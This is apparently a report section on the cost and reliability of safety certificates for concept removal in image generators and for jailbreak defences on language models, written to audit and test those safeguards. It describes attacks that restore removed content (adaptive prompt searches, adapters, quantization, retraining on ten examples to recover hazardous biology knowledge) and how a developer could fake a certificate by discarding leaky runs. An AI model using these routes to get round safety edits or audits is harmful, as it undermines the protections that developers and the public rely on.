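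An auditor could test the whole list on one set of pictures by drawing prompts from ordinary traffic and running 1,000 detectors on every picture. However, a low leak rate across all traffic would not show whether the edit had worked for rarely requested content. If only one request in 100,000 is for a particular painter's style, a model that produces it every time would leak it in 0.001% of pictures, well below a bound of 0.1%.

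Guarantees for individual prompts take far more computation. With noise on the embedding, being 99% confident that the bounds for 600 prompts all hold at once takes about 11,000 pictures per prompt instead of 4,603. That is 6.6 million pictures per concept, which would take one processor about 2,750 hours. For 1,000 concepts, it would take 314 years.

A guide model can take less compute for a long list of concepts because one model can serve every concept that is missing from its training data. Training TinyComma, the 1.8-billion-weight guide model of He and colleagues, on 169.5 billion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. An A100 at 40% of its top speed could do that in about 4,100 hours. But if a concept newly added to the list appears in the training data, the developer has to filter the data and train the guide again.

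### Certificates compared with attacks

Removing a concept takes much less time than certifying the result. The six removal methods that Mansi and colleagues tested took between 5 seconds and 2.8 minutes per concept, while the certificate took 25 minutes. On the same type of processor, the published attack times were 4 seconds for Ring-A-Bell, 40 minutes for MMA-Diffusion and 114 minutes for P4D. The last two attacks adapt to the model they target, and Mansi and colleagues conclude that certification is faster than such attacks.

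That conclusion may not hold for a 50-step model. The certificate would take about ten hours, but MMA-Diffusion's search would still take about 40 minutes because it uses the text encoder and doesn't run the denoiser.

The 114 minutes for P4D may also understate how long a full attack takes. The settings allow 3,000 search steps per prompt and up to 500 prompts per concept. Completing all 1.5 million steps in 114 minutes would require 219 steps per second, but the certificate's run time implies only about 65 denoiser passes per second. The published time therefore probably covers fewer prompts, or searches that stopped early.

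### What each request costs

Cheng and colleagues published response times for several defences on Llama 3 8B. Their own method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides random tokens from the model.

| Defence | Seconds per request |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | 1.95 to 2.15 |
| SmoothLLM | 2.10 |
| Erase-and-check | 4.20 |

These times are only a rough guide. For the version of Certified Semantic Smoothing that keeps 70% of the tokens, one table in the paper lists 1.95 seconds and another lists 98 milliseconds. The two tables also conflict on whether keeping more tokens makes the method faster or slower.

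Neither figure can include the 100,000 random selections behind each certificate, because fitting them into 1.95 seconds would leave only about 20 microseconds for each run of a model with 8 billion weights. All the certification experiments together took about 450 hours of processor time on H100s, which are faster chips than the A100. Users would get the faster answer, without a certificate for their particular prompt.

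Response time also understates the computing bill, because a server can process several copies of a prompt at once. With ten copies, SmoothLLM may take only two or three times as long as usual to answer, but the company still pays for ten answers. Wang and colleagues report that *CluCERT*, which replaces words with synonyms, is about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method, mainly because it takes the synonyms from a dictionary instead of asking a language model for them. But it still needs the model to classify 1,000 altered copies of each input.

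VALID's cost depends on how often the main model's answers pass the test. If each passes with probability *a*, the average number of answers generated per request is

(1 − (1 − a)ᵀ) / a

With an acceptance probability of a = 0.9 and a limit of T = 4 attempts, a request takes 1.11 attempts on average. An off-topic request that never passes uses all four, so an attacker can make the service more expensive to run without getting anything forbidden out of it. In the medical test of Emde and colleagues, the guide had 184 million weights and the main model 8 billion, so scoring an answer takes only about 2% of the computation needed to write it. But users have to wait for the complete answer, because VALID scores the whole text before accepting any of it.

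### Long answers and hidden reasoning

Sampling a language model costs more as its answers get longer. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, 1.45 billion answers of 500 tokens cost about $730,000. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the same test costs about $15 million. With that much reasoning, SmoothLLM with ten copies of the prompt would generate 105,000 tokens per request.

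Prompt length has a larger effect on erase-and-check. For a 10,000-token prompt, covering tokens added at the end still takes only 21 checks, although each check processes much more text. Covering up to three tokens added anywhere would take about 167 billion checks.

Reasoning raises a different problem for VALID, which needs the probability of the answer. When the model reasons before it answers, that probability is a sum over every line of reasoning it might have followed, which nobody can calculate. The developer can avoid the sum by treating the reasoning *r* that the model has just written as part of the prompt. The program then accepts the visible answer *y*, which has N tokens, only if

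L(y | x, r) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt or the reasoning, so the bound holds for every *r* and therefore for the average over all *r*. After a rejection, the program can draw a new answer from the same reasoning, so the company pays for the reasoning only once. The reasoning has to stay hidden because the test doesn't cover it.

This version may reject more good answers. After long reasoning, a model's answer is often almost fully determined, so L is close to 1. With k = 4, such an answer passes only if the guide gives its tokens a probability of at least 1/16 on average (the geometric mean). Each extra token tightens the bound when this average is below 1/16 and loosens it when the average is above. The guide therefore has to assign good answers average probabilities above the threshold and forbidden ones well below it.

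### Could AI-written proofs lower the cost?

Formal verification means writing a proof that a computer can check step by step. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

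EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests, that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs assume a particular type of processor and a simplified model of the operating system.

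*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that produced about 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. Nobody has to read them all, because the core of a proof checker called Rocq checked them against the stated properties. The project replaced a finite number of tests with a guarantee for every input up to a limit, as a certificate for concept removal is supposed to do.

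But the fuzz tests already defined success as "does not crash", which has an exact meaning for a program. "Contains a Van Gogh" has no comparable definition, so a proof would have to rely on a detector's output. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs have become easier to produce. If the definition is wrong, even a valid proof can be useless to the developer.

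Neural networks also lack the structure that makes ordinary code provable. A library usually has specific code that prevents crashes, such as a line that checks the length of an input before copying it. When Claude found bugs, it could patch the code and then prove the patched version correct. An edited image generator has no such line to stop it from painting a Van Gogh, so a proof has to follow the whole calculation, and the known bounds are too loose for that. An AI system may find better bounding methods, but it cannot prove that a model never produces the removed content if the model sometimes does. The developer would first have to change the model, probably by training it so that tight bounds are possible.

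*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for building, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean, another proof checker. It addresses a gap in ordinary verification, where developers usually export a network to a different format before analysing it. The exported copy may treat padding or attention differently from the original, and the proof may assume exact arithmetic although the processor rounds its results. A certificate that is correct for the analysed version may therefore not hold for the network in use.

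TorchLean uses one description of the network for both running and verifying it, and it can include rounding in the calculation. It checks bounds produced by outside programs before accepting them, and it has formal descriptions of attention and of a diffusion model's denoising steps. However, the proof does not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors. TorchLean makes bounds more trustworthy but does not tighten them, because they come from the same interval and CROWN methods that become loose in deep networks.

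AI-written proofs could already help with the mathematics behind certificates. A proof checker would have rejected the theorem for Certified Semantic Smoothing, because the theorem states a weaker condition than the one its proof derives. But it could not have checked whether the test prompts resemble what users type.

AI could also suggest what to prove. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to write certificates, and Lean or a solver for logical formulas to check them. For a denoiser, a language model might propose a region that contains the unfinished picture at every step, as the disk did for the rotating pair of numbers. A wrong guess would do no harm, because the checker would reject it. But checking a correct guess would still require a tight bound on what one denoising step does to the whole region.

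## Checking a certificate and knowing when it lapses

A proof checker can confirm that a bound follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether the assumptions hold for the system people use. Suppose a company has edited an image generator to remove Van Gogh's style and gives an auditor a certificate that reads "at most 2% leakage with 99% confidence". The attached records list 1,000 pictures, of which the detector flagged nine. The Clopper-Pearson bound for nine in 1,000 is 1.9%, so the arithmetic is right, but the certificate could still be false or cover something that doesn't matter.

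### The claim and the system it describes

The auditor first checks exactly what the certificate claims, because "at most 2% leakage" could refer to every prompt or to an average over many. If the company made one picture from each of 1,000 prompts, its records support only a claim about the average. A single clean picture shows, with 99% confidence, only that its prompt leaks at most 99% of the time. To claim at most 2% for every prompt at the same confidence, the company would have needed at least 228 pictures from each, all clean.

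She then reads the prompts. If only 100 of them asked for a Van Gogh and all nine leaks came from those, the bound for such requests is 18%. The source of the prompts also matters. For unsafe content, Mansi and colleagues used prompts already known to produce unsafe pictures and kept the most harmful, so their average probably overstates how often ordinary requests leak.

Next, she confirms that the certified system is the one in use. The weights, sampler, number of steps, guidance setting, filter and any added noise should all match. Two of these are easy to test from outside:

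- **Settings.** She runs 1,000 fresh prompts of the certified kind through the live service. If 40 leak, the live system almost certainly differs from the certified one or the certificate is false, because a true average of 2% would produce that many less than once in 10,000 tests.
- **Noise.** If the certificate depends on random noise added to the embedding, she requests the same prompt twice with the same seed. Two identical pictures mean that the noise is off or that the seed determines it, and either would void the guarantee.

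Outputs blocked by a filter need a separate count. Suppose the filter blocked another 80 Van Goghs during the certification run. In that case, the generator itself leaked 89 times in 1,000, which gives a bound of about 11%. The 2% figure may be fair for a service that always runs the filter, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter.

### The detector and the sample

The nine leaks are only the ones the detector caught. To estimate how many it missed, the auditor generates new pictures from the certified prompts with the edited model and has people label 500 that the detector did not flag.

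Suppose people find Van Gogh's style in ten of the 500. She now has two measurements, so she allows each a 0.5% chance of error to keep the total at 1%. The detected leaks are then at most 2.0% and the missed ones at most 4.2%, which raises the bound to 6.2%. Even if people had found nothing, 500 labels could rule out only a miss rate above 1.1%, and the bound would still have been 3.0%. Having people label all 1,000 original pictures without the detector would be simpler and, at five seconds each, would take less than an hour and a half.

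An auditor can check for independence by looking at how the leaks cluster. Suppose the 1,000 pictures are ten from each of 100 prompts, and all nine leaks came from one prompt. For a claim about new prompts, the auditor has only 100 independent observations. One prompt in 100 leaked, so with 99% confidence, at most 6.5% of new prompts would produce any leaks in ten runs. The average leakage cannot be higher than that share, so 6.5% is a valid bound, unlike the 1.9% that assumes all 1,000 pictures are independent.

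She also asks for a dated plan that fixes the sample size. With nine leaks, the bound falls just below 2% once the sample reaches about 935 pictures, so a certificate based on exactly 935 would suggest that someone watched the bound and stopped sampling as soon as it was low enough.

A developer can obtain a false certificate by discarding runs that leak. A run of 228 pictures with no leaks is enough to certify that a model leaks less than 2% of the time, and a model that leaks exactly 2% of the time has a 1% chance of producing such a run. If the developer tries 20 times and publishes the best run, the chance of a false certificate rises to 18%. Anyone checking the certificate should ask to see every run, because the unpublished ones would average between four and five leaks each.

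### Trying to break the bound

The evidence needed to refute a certificate depends on its claim. A fresh random sample from the certified distribution can refute a claim about the average leak rate, but an attack cannot. If the average is at most 2%, a random sample of 1,000 pictures would contain 32 or more leaks less than 1% of the time.

An auditor can refute a certificate that covers every prompt in a set by finding one prompt in that set that leaks more often than the certificate allows. If the limit is 2%, a single leaked picture isn't enough, because a search that tries 10,000 prompts once each would find about 200 leaks even if every prompt leaked exactly 2% of the time. The auditor therefore reruns the most promising prompts with fresh starting noise. If one of them leaks in 30 of 300 new pictures, when a 2% rate would produce about six, the certificate is false.

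The audit report should also list attacks from outside the set, separately, with the attacker's access, the number of queries and the detector used. A certificate for prompts that name Van Gogh can still be true if indirect descriptions of his paintings bring the style back 35% of the time, so the buyer needs both figures. Mansi and colleagues put their certified bound beside three attack success rates, as the fourth column of a table labelled as attack success rates. This makes it easy to compare the figures directly, although the bound is an average over one set and the success rates come from a search over another.

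### Changes that end the guarantee

A sampling or smoothing certificate does not cover a fine-tuned version of the model, because both kinds are based on measurements of one set of weights. The certificate still holds for the original weights, but that may not help if everyone uses a modified copy.

Adapters are easier to overlook because they leave the original file unchanged. They are small sets of extra weights, such as LoRA files, that users load alongside the original ones to add a style or a character. The file's checksum still matches the certificate, but the running model behaves differently. Quantization rounds the weights to save memory, which changes all of them slightly. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites other researchers' findings that quantization, later removal requests and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks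 can each bring removed knowledge back in language models. Someone could do any of these without intending to restore the knowledge.

New kinds of input can void a certificate even if the weights stay the same. A proof about written prompts does not cover a service that also accepts pictures. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes, over 5,000 times as much as the longest prompt that Stable Diffusion reads. That is enough for a user to include an example of the removed style with the request.

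Longer contexts have a similar effect. If a new text encoder accepts 512 tokens instead of 75, a guard that erases up to 75 tokens from the end no longer covers every suffix an attacker could add. For a language model, a bound measured on single questions does not apply to long conversations or pasted documents.

### Recovery by retraining

Retraining is the hardest of these changes to guard against, because anyone who has the weights can do it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) review research on removing knowledge from language models up to mid-2026. They distinguish three outcomes: the model stops expressing the knowledge, its internal representations carry less of it, or the model is equivalent to one retrained without it. They found no method that achieves this equivalence, which they consider the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge. They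 also found that most published evaluations assume an adversary who can only send prompts.

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026), measured how little retraining restores removed knowledge. They used a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25% and the unedited model scored 64.6%. They removed the knowledge with several methods, then briefly retrained each edited model. After retraining on only ten examples, a model edited with RMU, which scrambles the internal representations of a topic, scored 48.4%. One edited with DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals, scored 54.5%. Ten examples cannot contain the answers to a whole test, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

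A model that never had the knowledge can also learn it, so a fair test compares the edited model with one retrained from scratch without the removed material. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models, made this comparison for small image classifiers edited to forget one class.

The recovery could move the weights a straight-line distance of at most 0.4 or 0.8. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, a distance of 0.8 is the same as changing each weight by 0.00024. Classifiers edited by gradient ascent, or by a method based on influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected the weights, regained nearly all of their old accuracy on the forgotten class. Those edited by fine-tuning on the remaining data behaved much like the retrained model. So some edits remove more than others, but these classifiers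 had only ten classes. A 7-billion-weight Mistral language model also recovered a forgotten task after a small change to its weights.

### Bounding what a change of weights can restore

One response is to train the edited model so that the concept stays away throughout a neighbourhood of its weights:

minimise, over the weights θ, the largest value of leakage(θ + v) for any ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

People call this flattening because it removes nearby points where leakage rises steeply. If a developer could calculate the maximum exactly, its value would be a certificate for radius ρ. In practice, training only searches for a bad *v* and may miss the worst one.

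Tian and Zhou similarly train against disturbances in the outputs of selected attention heads, and their method withstood retraining better than the methods they compared it with. But the disturbances are in the model's activations, so the method has no proved radius in the weights. Dang and colleagues' theory is about protecting the knowledge the model keeps. They add noise during training so that words from the removed topic do not disrupt answers to harmless questions.

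Smoothing does give a theorem, by the same argument as for noise on an embedding but with the noise added to the weights instead. Zhang and colleagues take the argument from *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), where it bounds how much a model can learn from data altered to prevent learning.

Add Gaussian noise of size σ to every weight of the edited model, many times, and record each noisy copy's accuracy on the removed material. Now suppose that someone shifts the weights by a distance of at most η and then adds fresh noise of the same size. With probability at least *q*, the accuracy of the resulting model is no higher than the recorded accuracy at the quantile

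q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

For q = 90% and η = σ, q̄ is 98.9%, so the bound is the accuracy that 98.9% of the noisy copies do not exceed. Estimating it with 99% confidence takes at least 407 copies. This minimum rises to about 8,900 for η = 2σ and about 500,000 for η = 3σ. More noise would extend the radius, but *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* warns that it can also loosen the bound. In one of the paper's examples, the certified accuracy was 61% at a distance of 1, compared with an accuracy of 52% at a distance of 0.

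The theorem has a serious gap for certification because it does not limit the accuracy of the specific model someone gets by retraining. It covers a randomly chosen noisy model near the shifted weights, and only with probability *q*, while retraining produces one exact set of weights, chosen because it works.

Zhang and colleagues add a second theorem for certified data deletion, where each run of the deletion procedure ends at different weights. It is meant to let a developer certify one model and transfer the bound to the others. If ε and ζ measure how far the procedure's results may differ from retraining, the transfer holds with probability at least

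e^(−ε) · (Pr[a run ends within η of the certified model] − ζ)

With ε = 1, this is at most 37%, even if every run ends within η. In large models, hardly any runs would end that close. If two runs of a ResNet-18 differed only by independent noise of 0.001 in each weight, they would end about 4.7 apart, well beyond the distance of 0.8 in the recovery tests.

The proof also establishes a weaker result than the theorem. It uses the whole distance η to cover the difference between two runs, although the theorem allows a further shift of η afterwards. Covering both would require 2η in the formula for q̄.

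### An ownership mark with a proved radius

*Cert-LAS*, presented at ICML in 2026, certifies that a mark identifying an image generator's owner survives changes to the generator's weights. The owner trains the generator so that its pictures of cats look normal but a private classifier, a second copy of Stable Diffusion, tends to label them as dogs. To check a suspect model, a verifier obtains its weights, adds random noise to them many times, generates pictures from each noisy copy and counts the wrong labels. In the tests, the classifier mislabeled the marked model's pictures every time and an unmarked model's pictures 12.5% of the time. The threshold for claiming ownership was 42.6%.

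The theorem guarantees that the count stays above the threshold for any change to the weights within a certain radius, although the threshold comes from an approximate formula for the variance. On the conference's page for *Cert-LAS*, the team describes the mark as safe "as long as any tampering stays within a measurable limit". That limit was 1.43 to 1.68 times the noise level of 0.01 per weight, depending on the setting. If every layer received the same noise, the largest certified change would have a length of about 0.017, spread over roughly 860 million weights.

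Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights out of this region in its first step. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, that step changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At the rate of 0.00001 that the team used in its fine-tuning study, the step has a length of 0.00001 × √860,000,000, or about 0.29, which is 17 times the certified limit. *Cert-LAS* gives some layers more noise than others, but this cannot bring such an even change inside the radius. Rounding errors of 0.0001 per weight would move the weights a distance of 2.9.

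In tests, the mark survived much larger changes than the proof guarantees. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on any of four image collections, the team still detected it in more than 99% of cases, and it survived moderate quantization. Against a deliberate attack of length 0.8, about 48 times the certified limit, one test still detected the mark 96.5% of the time, but the test the theorem covers detected it only about 67% of the time.

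A larger radius would not be enough to make the same theorem work for a removed concept. The theorem describes the test run by the verifier of an ownership mark, who adds the noise to the weights herself. Someone who wants an image in Van Gogh's style from a downloaded model has no reason to add noise, and can keep training the model until it produces one.
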